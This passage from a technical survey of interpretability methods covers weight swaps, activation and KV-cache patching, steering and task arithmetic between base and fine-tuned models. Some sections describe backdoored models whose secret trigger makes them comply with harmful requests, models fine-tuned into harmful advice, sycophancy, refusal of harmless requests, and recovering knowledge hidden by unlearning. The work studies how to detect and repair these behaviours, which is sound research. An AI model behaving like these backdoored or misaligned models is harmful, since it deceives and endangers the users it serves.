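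Layers that were ambient individually were often not ambient together. In a 152-layer network, resetting a single block of layers raised the error rate on a standard image dataset from 8.5% to 8.7% on average. Resetting all of these blocks at once did far more damage, although the network could tolerate resetting about half of them if Zhang and colleagues chose the right half. This is the same redundancy as in the toy model, where either component was enough. A follow-up, *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019), moved layers gradually back towards their starting values, and performance got steadily worse.

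### A model that gets worse before it gets better

Dahiya and Blondin used a standard test for language models called indirect object identification. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", which has appeared only once, and the tempting wrong one is "John", which has appeared twice. The measure is the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gives to the two names:

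LD = score(name mentioned once) − score(repeated name)

Accuracy is the share of prompts where LD is positive, so guessing would give 50%.

They tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints each. Accuracy began near 50%, fell to between 29% and 36% within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and then rose to nearly 100%. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of the 160M model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Meanwhile, the model kept improving at predicting ordinary text, as its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, where accuracy on the names was lowest, and to 2.68 at step 10,000.

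"Worse than chance" applies only to the choice between the two names. At its lowest point, the 160M model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On 98.7% of prompts, neither name was its most likely next token.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two abilities that develop at different times. Early on, some heads copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence and raise its score. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages from sentences without a repeated name improved LD in all three models. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads raised the new name's score instead, which is good evidence that they copy names.

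Another head later counteracts the copying. To find it, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each head in the final model with an average and picked the head whose replacement lowered LD most. In the 160M model, this is head 9 in layer 8. At the end of training, 93% of its attention from the last token goes to the second "John", and its output lowers John's score. That share was 0.9% at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, as accuracy recovered.

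### Grafting the output or transplanting the weights

A head that becomes active as performance improves may not be causing the improvement. Dahiya and Blondin tested for causation in two ways.

In the output graft, the researchers run the final model on the prompt, record the suppressing head's output, and use it to replace the output of the same head in the early model. Like any activation patching, this also carries over what the final model's earlier layers contributed to that output.

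The weight transplant copies the head's query, key, value and output matrices into the early model, along with its query, key and value biases. (The head swaps in Weight Patching leave out the key and value weights.) The early model then runs normally, and the transplanted head computes a new output from the early model's own residual stream. Any improvement must come from the head's new weights, because nothing else in the early model has changed.

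| Model | LD, early | LD, early with transplant | LD, final | Recovery | Accuracy, before and after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | 32% → 69% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 29% → 89% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 36% → 81% |

Moving one mature head into the early model is enough to make it prefer the correct name on most prompts, even though the smallest model has 144 heads and the 410M model has 384. The early model's residual stream must already contain information that distinguishes the second "John", in a form the new weights can use, or they could not find it. So a large part of what the early model lacked was a head that could use this information.

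As a control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted a random group of eight heads instead. Recovery was −5% in the 160M model, 11% in the 410M model and 6% in the 1B model, so transplanting final weights isn't enough on its own to produce a large recovery. But the random groups excluded the twenty heads that most directly promote the correct name, which are the heads most likely to raise recovery. The control therefore doesn't show that the suppressing head is the best single head to transplant. Transplanting each of the 160M model's 144 heads in turn would settle this for that model and would take little compute.

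The new weights might also help only because they are larger. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, found this in a small image network. They trained it on random labels, reset everything except the last layer to its starting values, and trained it again on different random labels. Keeping the last layer made the second round faster, but the advantage disappeared when they shrank its weights back to their original overall size. Keeping the convolutional layers instead also helped, and shrinking their weights in the same way made almost no difference.

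The size of the head's output alone doesn't explain the Pythia result. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised LD in the 160M model only from −0.75 to −0.54, and accuracy from 32% to 36%. The early head puts under 1% of its attention on the second "John", so scaling its output mostly amplifies information from other tokens. Training has to change where the head attends, what it outputs, or both. Transplanting the query and key matrices separately from the value and output matrices would show how much each change contributes.

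The output graft also worked, but less well. It raised LD by 0.58 in the 160M model and 0.75 in the 410M model, compared with 1.60 and 2.58 for the transplant. As a control, grafting the output of a single other head with an output of similar size changed LD by +0.01 and −0.35. This control is a closer match than the group of eight random heads, although it tests the head's output rather than its weights.

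The head's output from the final model helps the early model less than the output the transplanted head computes there, even though the early model's stream is much less developed. One possible reason is that the later layers and the final scoring matrix also changed during training, so the same vector can have a different effect in the early model. The transplanted head's output may suit the early model better, for instance by being larger relative to the rest of the stream. Comparing the two outputs on the same prompts would help explain the difference.

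### Why one head is not the whole computation

Transplanting the suppressing head alone recovers 35% to 68% of the gap, and heads that promote the correct name account for some of the rest. In the 410M model, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the suppressing head together with the eight heads that promote it most strongly, which raised recovery from 68% to 88% and accuracy from 89% to 93%. They did not run this test on the other two models.

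The final model can also do the task without the suppressing head. Replacing the head's output with an average still left accuracy at 78% in the 160M model, 90% in the 410M model and 99% in the 1B model, although LD fell considerably. The early version of the head does almost nothing on this task, so this replacement is roughly equivalent to restoring the head's early weights. On that assumption, the fall in LD approximates the reversion loss.

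| Model | Recovery from the head alone | Approximate reversion loss | Implied recovery from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 35% | 59% | 41% |
| Pythia 410M | 68% | 46% | 54% |
| Pythia 1B | 41% | 42% | 58% |

The last column uses the identity between the two measures. Moving all the final weights except this head's into the early model would close roughly half of the gap.

If the head worked independently of the rest of the model, its recovery and reversion loss would be equal, as they nearly are in the 1B model. In the 160M model, the head contributes more among the final weights than among the early ones, so it seems to depend on other things the model learns later. In the 410M model, it contributes less among the final weights, perhaps because other components partly do the same job by then. The 68% is therefore the effect of adding the head to one particular early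 model, not the head's share of the computation.

LD also favours a suppressing head, because it rises when John's score falls, even if Mary's score stays the same. For the copying heads, Dahiya and Blondin also used a stricter measure, in which the correct name has to gain on an unmentioned third name as well as on the repeated one. But they report the transplants using only the two names in the prompt, so the results show that the early model stops preferring "John", but not that it becomes much more likely to answer "Mary".

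### Pairs from separate training runs

In the Pythia transplants, the recipient is an ancestor of the donor. Two models from separate runs are not related in this way, even if they share an architecture and training data. Dahiya and Blondin also looked for suppressing heads in two independently trained copies of GPT-2 Small. Both have one in layer 10, but it is head 10 in the first model and head 7 in the second. Copying head 10 from the first model into the second would overwrite a head that may do something different.

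Putting it in position 7 instead would probably not work either, because the residual streams of separately trained models can also be rotated relative to each other.

Li and Shen also blended their two 160M Pythia models without alignment. The worst blend's loss was 6.28 higher than the average loss of the two originals, which is roughly like giving the correct next token a 500 times lower probability. Aligning the models by the similarity of their weights reduced this gap only to 6.04, but adjusting the alignment to lower the blends' loss reduced it to 0.18.

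Starting from the same random weights isn't enough to avoid the problem. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* trained pairs of image models from identical random weights and still found a clear drop in performance at weights between the two. On three of the four datasets, pairs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights were about four times closer together than pairs trained from random weights. Shared starting weights seem to help reliably only if they have already had substantial training.

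*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (Truong, 2026) combined separate runs in another way. The experiments concern grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones only much later. Truong trained one-layer transformers to add or multiply numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Networks can solve these tasks with periodic patterns, and the frequencies of those patterns vary between runs.

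Truong treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into its length and its direction:

θ = r · u

where r is the length (the norm) and u is a vector of length 1. Given two networks A and B that had not yet grokked, Truong built one hybrid with B's length and A's direction, r_B · u_A, and another with A's length and B's direction. Both then continued training. In all 40 cases, across 20 pairs of networks, the hybrid's final frequencies were closer to those of the run that had supplied the direction. The length had a weaker effect, moving the time of grokking about 30% of the way towards that of the run that had supplied it.

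The hybrid in the first result, r_B · u_A, is network A with every weight multiplied by r_B / r_A, so it contains no individual weights from B and works without any alignment. The experiment shows that rescaling a half-trained network rarely changes which solution it reaches, but it does not show that part of one network can work inside another.

In a second experiment, Truong did mix the two networks, keeping A's norm and turning its direction towards B's in steps. The final frequencies stayed close to A's and then switched abruptly to B's. The switch came 24% to 44% of the way to B when A had a large norm, and 64% to 89% of the way when A had a small norm. Truong concludes that networks with large norms are easier to overwrite.

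The early switch may reflect how far B had developed rather than how easily A could be overwritten. Networks with smaller norms were closer to grokking, and Truong mostly chose pairs whose norms were far apart. When A had a large norm, B would usually have had a small one and been closer to its own solution. Testing pairs with similar norms would help to separate the two explanations.

Truong deliberately did not align the networks, so the intermediate mixtures combine neurons that may have unrelated functions. Further training can repair such a mixture, so Truong's experiment shows which solution a network will reach if it keeps learning, but the weights that produce this solution may no longer be those from either run. Dahiya and Blondin tested their hybrids without further training, so the Pythia transplants show what a head's weights can do in the model that receives them.

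## Copying activations between the two models instead of weights

The output graft in Pythia is an example of cross-model activation patching, in which a researcher runs both models on the same input and replaces an internal value in one with the matching value from the other. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs that differ in some detail, such as a name. Cross-model patching keeps the input the same, so any difference between the two values comes from training.

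### What a pasted value contains

A component's output depends on its weights W and on the input x that reaches it. If f is the function it computes, copying from the modified model into the base gives

weight swap: f(x_base, W_modified)

activation paste: f(x_modified, W_modified)

The pasted value therefore includes the effects of every modified weight earlier in the model, while the swapped weights act on input computed by the base model. This makes a large difference to b in the toy model with two components in series, where b amplifies the output of a.

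| Component | Recovery from swapping its weights | Recovery from pasting its output |
|---|---|---|
| a | 25% | 25% |
| b | 25% | 100% |

Now suppose training had changed only a, so that b is 1 in both models and the score rises from 1 to 3. Swapping b's weights would not change the score, but pasting its output would still recover 100% of the rise. Pasting can therefore attribute the whole rise to a component that training didn't change, which helps to explain why Sun and colleagues got such different rankings from the two methods.

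The two methods agree when a paste covers the whole residual stream at every position, as in Zhou's experiment on early and late layers.

### Entity tracking and preference tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, using models that are now old. Llama-7B was given a list of seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in box F") and had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". It was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%, although nothing in their training was about boxes.

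In the base model, 72 attention heads were enough to reach the full 66% when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The same 72 heads reached 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat. Prakash and colleagues describe these scores as 89% and 88% of the fine-tuned performance, but the base model already reached 66%. The gains of 7 and 6 points are 44% and 38% of the 16-point improvement from fine-tuning. The rest of the improvement needed other heads, and a separate search in each fine-tuned model found a larger set of 175.

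They then pasted the outputs of groups of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Pasting only the heads that attend to the right object and copy its name to the end of the sentence raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned level. Pasting the heads that pass on the position of the right box also helped a lot. The name-copying heads come last in the chain, so their outputs already include any improvement in the position signal. Their result therefore shows that Llama-7B's later layers can use the improved output, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the heads that produced it.

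*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, October 2025) copied the activations of whole layers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model. For 80 pairs of replies, it measured how much more probability the model assigned to the reply people had preferred than to the other. Copying raised this margin most in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16, and had little effect in early and late layers. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning is localised in the middle layers.

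The conclusion doesn't follow, because the state after layer 8 includes the effects of all the layers before it. Pasting the state after the last layer at every position should reproduce the tuned model almost exactly. If that has little effect on the margin, the tuned model must barely differ from the base on these pairs, and the peak in the middle comes from a hybrid that outscores both. If the paste covered only some positions, the peak depends on which ones. A regression that Chaudhury presents as further support also has the wrong sign. Its only non-zero coefficient, for layer 8, is negative, so a larger difference between the two models at that layer went with a smaller gain.

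Researchers can also paste only part of a state. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which raised accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. Training also visibly sharpened the circular patterns in which the model represents these numbers. But pasting only the sharpened patterns into the base model raised accuracy to 37.3%, and pasting a random set of directions of the same size had an equally small effect. Pasting the 16 directions with the largest differences between the two models recovered most of the gain. The sharper patterns may still be necessary for the gain, but they are not sufficient.

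### Patching the KV cache

When a fine-tuned model answers differently, the cause may lie in how it processes the prompt or in how it writes the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, separated the two by exchanging the keys and values that a model stores for each token it has processed. In a standard transformer, this store is the only route by which earlier tokens can affect later ones. They exchanged it at three levels of coverage:

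- every prompt token except the last
- the whole prompt
- the whole prompt and every token of the answer, with each answer token's keys and values replaced once the model has chosen that token

At the first level, copying activations is also a weight swap. The fine-tuned model processes all but the last prompt token, and the base model processes the rest. The dynamic weight grafting of Nief and colleagues would produce the same hybrid with fine-tuned weights at those earlier tokens. Copying in the other direction gives the complementary hybrid, with base weights before the last prompt token and fine-tuned weights from that token onwards. The two directions therefore test whether the fine-tuned weights in either part are sufficient alone. The third level has no equivalent weight swap, because both models process every token of the answer.

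Loos and Eberle trained adapters for 12 tasks on each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These "base" models were already instruction-tuned. Four tasks taught response habits: always answering in German, writing without capitals, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number. Four taught dispositions. Three of these used bad medical, financial or sports advice, which makes models give harmful answers on other subjects too, and the fourth taught the model to agree with false claims. The last four taught skills: turning shipping records into JSON, parsing requests into labelled trees, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols (one task per language). Each task had 43 to 150 test prompts, with 20 answers to each prompt.

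The experiment has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the base model shows the behaviour when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and whether the fine-tuned model still shows it when given the base model's cache.

| | Fine-tuned model loses it with the base cache | Fine-tuned model keeps it with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model shows it with the fine-tuned cache** | German, no capitals, refusal, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen), harmful answers, agreeing with false claims | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
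| **Base model doesn't show it** | Harmful answers in Qwen when the paste leaves out the last prompt token | JSON, parsing, both transcription tasks |

Habits and dispositions mostly transfer with the processed prompt, while skills depend on the modified weights being in place as the model writes its answer. The table simplifies some partial effects. Qwen2.5 with the fine-tuned cache avoided capitals in only about 48% of answers, and the transcription skills transferred to some extent. Harmful answers were rare even in the fine-tuned models. They made up 7.2% of answers from the Qwen2.5 model trained on medical advice. The base model gave none without the fine-tuned cache and 4.8% with the full cache, a recovery of 67%.

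The split probably arises because the base models can already do what the habits require. Loos and Eberle note that a plain instruction in the prompt can produce all four, so the cache only has to trigger an existing ability. The JSON task, however, uses key names, unit conversions and codes that appear only in the training data. The scoring also favours the habits, because a JSON answer scores zero unless the whole record is correct, even if the skill has partly transferred. Other researchers have successfully trained caches specifically to carry reasoning skills, so this result shows what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache rather than the most a cache can hold.

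New facts behaved more like skills in the film experiments, where most models needed fine-tuned weights at the last token to name the right actor.

Some low scores come from broken output rather than a missing behaviour. When the fine-tuned models parsed requests using the base model's cache for both the prompt and the answer, 17% to 41% of their answers became repetitive.

### A few fixed tokens and the learning rate

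Loos and Eberle also extended the pasted cache one token at a time and compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with those of both models. In Qwen2.5, the predictions moved sharply towards the fine-tuned model's at a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template (the fixed text that marks whose turn it is). The user's words mostly made little difference.

Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, which makes the pattern clearer. When activations were pasted for everything up to the end of the user's message, its habits and dispositions scored only 0.02 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 (like the base) to 1 (like the fine-tuned model). Nearly all of the remaining shift came from the nine template tokens that follow the message. These tokens are the same in every training example, so fine-tuning can attach a behaviour to them whatever the user asks. The scores are based on predictions along existing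 answers, so they don't directly show what the hybrid would write.

Where the behaviour appears to be depends heavily on how hard the model was trained. The main experiments used adapters trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Loos and Eberle repeated the German task on Qwen2.5 with other learning rates and with full fine-tuning, without copying activations at the last prompt token.

| Training | German answers from the base with the fine-tuned cache | German answers from the fine-tuned model with the base cache |
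|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 10⁻⁵ | 78–97% (range over all adapter learning rates) | almost none |
| Adapter, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 78–97% (same range) | 86% |
| Full, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72% | 92% |
| Full, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 21% | 97% |

With gentle training, the processed prompt is both sufficient and necessary. With stronger training, either the processed prompt or the weights used during writing are enough, and in the last row the behaviour depends mostly on those weights, as a skill does. Whether the cache carries the behaviour of answering in German therefore depends on the particular fine-tuned model. JSON extraction and parsing were more stable, since the base model still scored 0% on both when given the cache of an adapter trained at 10⁻⁴. In the film experiments, heavier training also seemed to make the two pathways more redundant.

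### Swapping only where the heads attend

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, copied only the attention pattern, the set of shares aᵢⱼ in the formula for a head's output, and kept the recipient's values for everything else in the formula. They studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user who writes "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final stage of reinforcement learning than just before it. They gave each checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This transferred 72% to 73% of the difference in the cue's effect in Tulu and 61% to 62% in OLMo, depending on the direction of the swap. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

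They had set a rule in advance that the six layers must move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set of layers. The swap failed this test in Tulu because random sets that included layer 17 moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the chosen layers. Layer 17 contains a head that Gupta and colleagues had already found important for the cue's effect. They then drew 20 new random sets for each model, all excluding that layer, and none moved as much as 30% in either direction.

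The second round is good evidence that disturbing just any six layers doesn't produce the effect. It is weaker evidence that the six middle layers are special, because the researchers excluded layer 17 only after seeing the first results on the same questions. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference, and swapping it together with the six middle layers moved 88% to 89%. The separate effects add up to well over 100%, so they must overlap, as expected if layer 17's attention pattern already reflects changes from the middle layers.

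In three models from the same study, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their values from a prompt without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. But copying the base model's query and output weights for six such heads into Tulu's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint barely changed its rate of following the cue, which went from 80% to between 81% and 82%. The heads carry the cue's effect, but those weights don't store the difference between the two models. Copying the fine-tuned checkpoint's first twelve layers into the base model raised its rate of following the cue from 21% to 90%. It also raised accuracy without a cue from 3% to 72%, so much of the increase may come from being able to answer in chat format at all.

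These weight copies were between the base model and a fine-tuned one, while the attention swap was between the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. The two results therefore don't show whether reinforcement learning changed the weights of the middle layers or only the inputs they receive. Swapping the query and key weights of those six layers between the same two checkpoints would test this.

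### Repairing a model with 17 heads

Pasted activations can also undo a behaviour. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of the original model. The researcher searched 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the MLPs for outputs to replace, adding one head or slice at a time and keeping it if it made the model favour safer answers without lowering its score on unrelated science questions too much. The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

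A language model then judged written answers to 36 new questions without knowing which version had produced them.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 head outputs pasted | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

As a control, the researcher pasted 17 random units. These raised the margin in favour of the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads. The chosen heads also raised the margin on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so their effect isn't limited to medicine. The judge didn't see answers from the random version. For a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, the researcher loosened the limit on the science score. Safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with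 24 for the original model.

This is a striking repair, but it doesn't show that the bad advice is stored in 17 heads. Both models have to run side by side, and the original model computes each pasted output from its own residual stream, which the harmful training never touched. The researcher describes the adapter as changing only MLP weights. If so, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and swapping those weights would repair nothing. (The description may be wrong, because the search began with the 200 units that the adapter had changed most, and that list shouldn't then have included any heads.)

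### Both kinds of copy on the same checkpoints

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped weights and copied activations between the same pairs of checkpoints. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and supervised fine-tuning changed how well OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B did this. Joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other traced the change to weights in the early layers. But when Laubrock copied activations from the middle of the network onwards, the change transferred with the states at the question and answer cue that follow the text, not with the states of the text itself.

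These results are compatible because new weights in the early layers alter the processing, and by the middle of the network the effect has reached the positions from which the model produces its answer. When Laubrock copied activations from lower layers, those at the text's positions did contribute in one of the two models. The same pattern appeared with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which fine-tuning taught the models to judge correctly. The weights responsible were in the middle layers, but from mid-depth onward, copying the activations at the positions after the statement transferred the improvement.

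Copying activations at successive layers can trace an effect through the model, while swapping weights is a way to find the training changes that produce it. Either method can miss a real effect, because the recipient model may not supply the input that swapped weights need, or its later layers may not be able to use the copied activations.

When a component scores high in a paste and low in a swap, the reversion test suggested earlier for the instruction-following heads helps to show whether the component learned anything. It runs the component's base weights on the modified model's input, f(x_modified, W_base), a combination that neither the paste nor the swap covers.

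## How weight swapping differs from steering and model editing

Weight swaps and activation patches copy values that one of two models already has. Activation steering, task arithmetic and model editing can give a model values that neither had, and researchers use them mainly to change behaviour rather than explain it. A weight swap is a form of task arithmetic that adds only part of the difference between the two models' weights, with the strength fixed at 1. The biggest practical difference is that steering and editing give researchers more freedom to choose the change. An edit designed to produce a behaviour can succeed in many parts of a model, so its success is weak evidence about where training put that behaviour.

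### The formulas side by side

| Method | Formula | Source of the change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | h → h + αv | Usually the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts | As long as someone keeps adding it |
| Task arithmetic | θ → θ + λΔ | Fine-tuning, rescaled | Saved in the weights |
| Weight swap | θ(base) → θ(base) + m ∘ Δ | Fine-tuning, at full strength in chosen positions | Saved in the weights, or one token at a time in dynamic weight grafting |
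| ROME (model editing) | W → W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ | A new calculation for one fact | Saved in the weights |

In the first row, h is an activation vector, v is a direction and α is the steering strength. In the second, λ scales the whole weight difference Δ. A later part of this section explains the symbols for ROME.

Task arithmetic and weight swaps are both cases of

θ(new) = θ(base) + λ(m ∘ Δ)

Task arithmetic sets every entry of the mask m to 1 and varies λ, while a swap sets λ to 1 and uses a mask of zeros and ones. If three weights are (2, 5, −1) in the base model and (3, 4, 1) in the modified one, then the difference Δ is (1, −1, 2).

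- Adding half of the difference gives (2.5, 4.5, 0).
- Subtracting all of it gives (1, 6, −3).
- Swapping only the third weight, with m = (0, 0, 1), gives (2, 5, 1).

Only swapping leaves every weight at its value in one of the two checkpoints. Merging by component score is an intermediate case, because it can add a different fraction of the difference between the checkpoints for each component.

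### What a fixed vector leaves out

Steering is also a kind of weight change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the output of a steered layer as Wh + b + αv, where b is the layer's bias, a constant added to every output. Adding αv at every step has the same effect as replacing b with b + αv, so saving the new bias makes the steering permanent.

Changing a weight matrix adds an amount to the output that depends on the input, while changing a bias adds the same amount for every input. If training changes W by ΔW, the output for input h changes by ΔW · h. Suppose this change is 2h in some coordinate, and h is 0 on ordinary prompts and 3 on prompts that contain an instruction. The new weights then add 0 on ordinary prompts and 6 on prompts with an instruction. A steering vector set to the average adds 3 on both, which is half of what the new weights add when there is an instruction and 3 too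 much when there isn't.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn an adapter into a steering vector in much this way. They scale the adapter by a strength s and treat its effect on a layer's state as a straight line:

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s

Kunda and colleagues average the slope ∂h/∂s over many inputs to get one vector, which they add to the activations. This vector ignores how the slope varies between inputs. It also ignores any curve in the true effect, and the bound on the resulting error grows with the square of s. They still report more accurate control than with the existing steering methods they tested, so the linear approximation can be useful. Weight Patching uses the same approximation for its linear estimate, but applies it to one component at a time.

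Researchers can also transfer a direction between checkpoints without swapping weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, extracted a direction associated with harmful answers from one Qwen2.5 checkpoint and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Its later layers could evidently act on the direction, but the experiment doesn't show which of the first model's weights produced it.

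When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the same direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers unexpectedly rose from about 24% to about 50%. So a direction's effect on a finished model is a poor guide to its effect during training.

Saving a change in the weights doesn't guarantee that the new behaviour lasts. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into a model's weights and then trained the model further. The original behaviour could return even though the training had not reversed the edit.

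### Scaling and subtracting the whole difference

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task arithmetic as a way to add, remove and combine abilities. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled version of the weight difference from the original model reduced toxic outputs to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect on toxicity, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8%.

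Swapping weights between the two checkpoints could not have produced this model, because its weights lie on the opposite side of the base model from the toxic model's. The result shows that the direction of the change matters, but it does not show which layers or components carry the toxicity.

Weight differences from several tasks can also be added together. A model combining eight image classification tasks kept, on average, 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separate specialists. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes such results to weight disentanglement, meaning that each task's weight difference mostly affects the model on that task's own inputs. Two tasks' differences can change all the same weights and still have little effect on how the model handles each other's inputs.

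### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, try to separate one trait from incidental changes, such as the style and length of the training answers, by subtracting two fine-tuned models with opposite behaviours. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model simple questions with a system prompt that requests the trait, and again with one that requests its opposite.
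2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one small adapter on each set of answers.
3. Subtract the negative model's weights from the positive model's: w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Add λw to a model to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both models learned. Suppose a weight starts at 1. Learning the trait moves it by +0.3, learning the opposite moves it by −0.3, and learning the format of the answers moves it by +0.5 in both cases. The two models end up at 1.8 and 1.2, so w is 0.6, all of it due to the trait. Subtracting the original weight from the positive model's weight would give 0.8, with 0.5 of it due to the format. Real fine-tuned models are not exact mirror images, so the cancellation will only be partial.

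Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their test questions differed more from the training questions than those in earlier steering studies. Activation steering had a surprisingly weak effect. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing what the answers said and not just their tone. It could also change behaviour further before the model's general abilities suffered.

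In a second experiment with a more obvious trap, they fine-tuned a model on maths questions where the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested it on questions where the suggestion was always wrong. Weight steering again did more than activation steering to reduce the model's reliance on the user. On other tasks, weight steering could undo some of the sycophancy that fine-tuning had introduced while keeping the gains in task performance.

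These results favour weight steering over persona vectors, but other activation methods might do better. Fierro and Roger studied only one activation method closely, and they measured side effects only with multiple-choice tests.

Other attempts to steer sycophancy through activations have had mixed results. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering worked only in a small set of middle-layer heads. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no useful direction. But in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), ready-made vectors for roles such as sceptic and judge reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a vector built specifically for it. The two kinds of vector were largely independent, so steering can reduce sycophancy without using the direction that represents it.

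Contrastive weight steering applies w to all the weights and doesn't locate the trait. But θ₊ and θ₋ would make a good pair for weight swaps. They had the same kind of training on the same questions, so a swap between them would transfer fewer unrelated changes than a swap between either one and its base model.

### Reading the weight difference

The methods so far need a behaviour to test. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weight difference alone and try to discover what fine-tuning taught. They use singular value decomposition, which splits the change in a matrix into simple parts:

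ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ and adds a multiple of one output direction uᵢ, with σᵢ setting its size. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest output directions from the attention output matrix in each layer, and 20 more from the matrix that produces the MLP's output. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations normally align with each direction. If a later input falls outside the recorded range, they flag it. They can also remove the flagged direction from the activation a:

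a(new) = a − (a · u)u

If a is (3, 4) and u is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0).

They tested this on models with backdoors, where a secret trigger in the prompt makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. A repeat with other trigger words worked much better.

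The same directions can restore abilities that training had suppressed. Zephyr-RMU is a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Steering along directions from its weight difference recovered 77% of its original performance on a biology test, which suggests the model still had much of the knowledge.

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran three instruction-tuned models on a million conversations and had a language model describe what each direction responded to. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions linked to emoji, Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B had one. On prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly singled out Qwen, but the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour, since OLMo had fewer than Llama and used emoji about four times as often. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data,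 but none of its directions was labelled political.

A direction with a large singular value may not carry the behaviour of interest. In the code-writing models described earlier, the weight change was spread over so many directions that a list of the top 20 would miss most of it. The approach probably works best when training has made a narrow change, such as a backdoor. One could test a direction's effect by adding only σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ to the base model's matrix and measuring the behaviour. This would be like a weight swap, with a direction as the unit instead of a head or neuron.

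Model edits can be easier to recognise. A ROME edit is a single term of the form uvᵀ, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this form to identify the edited layer from the weights.

### How ROME writes a new fact

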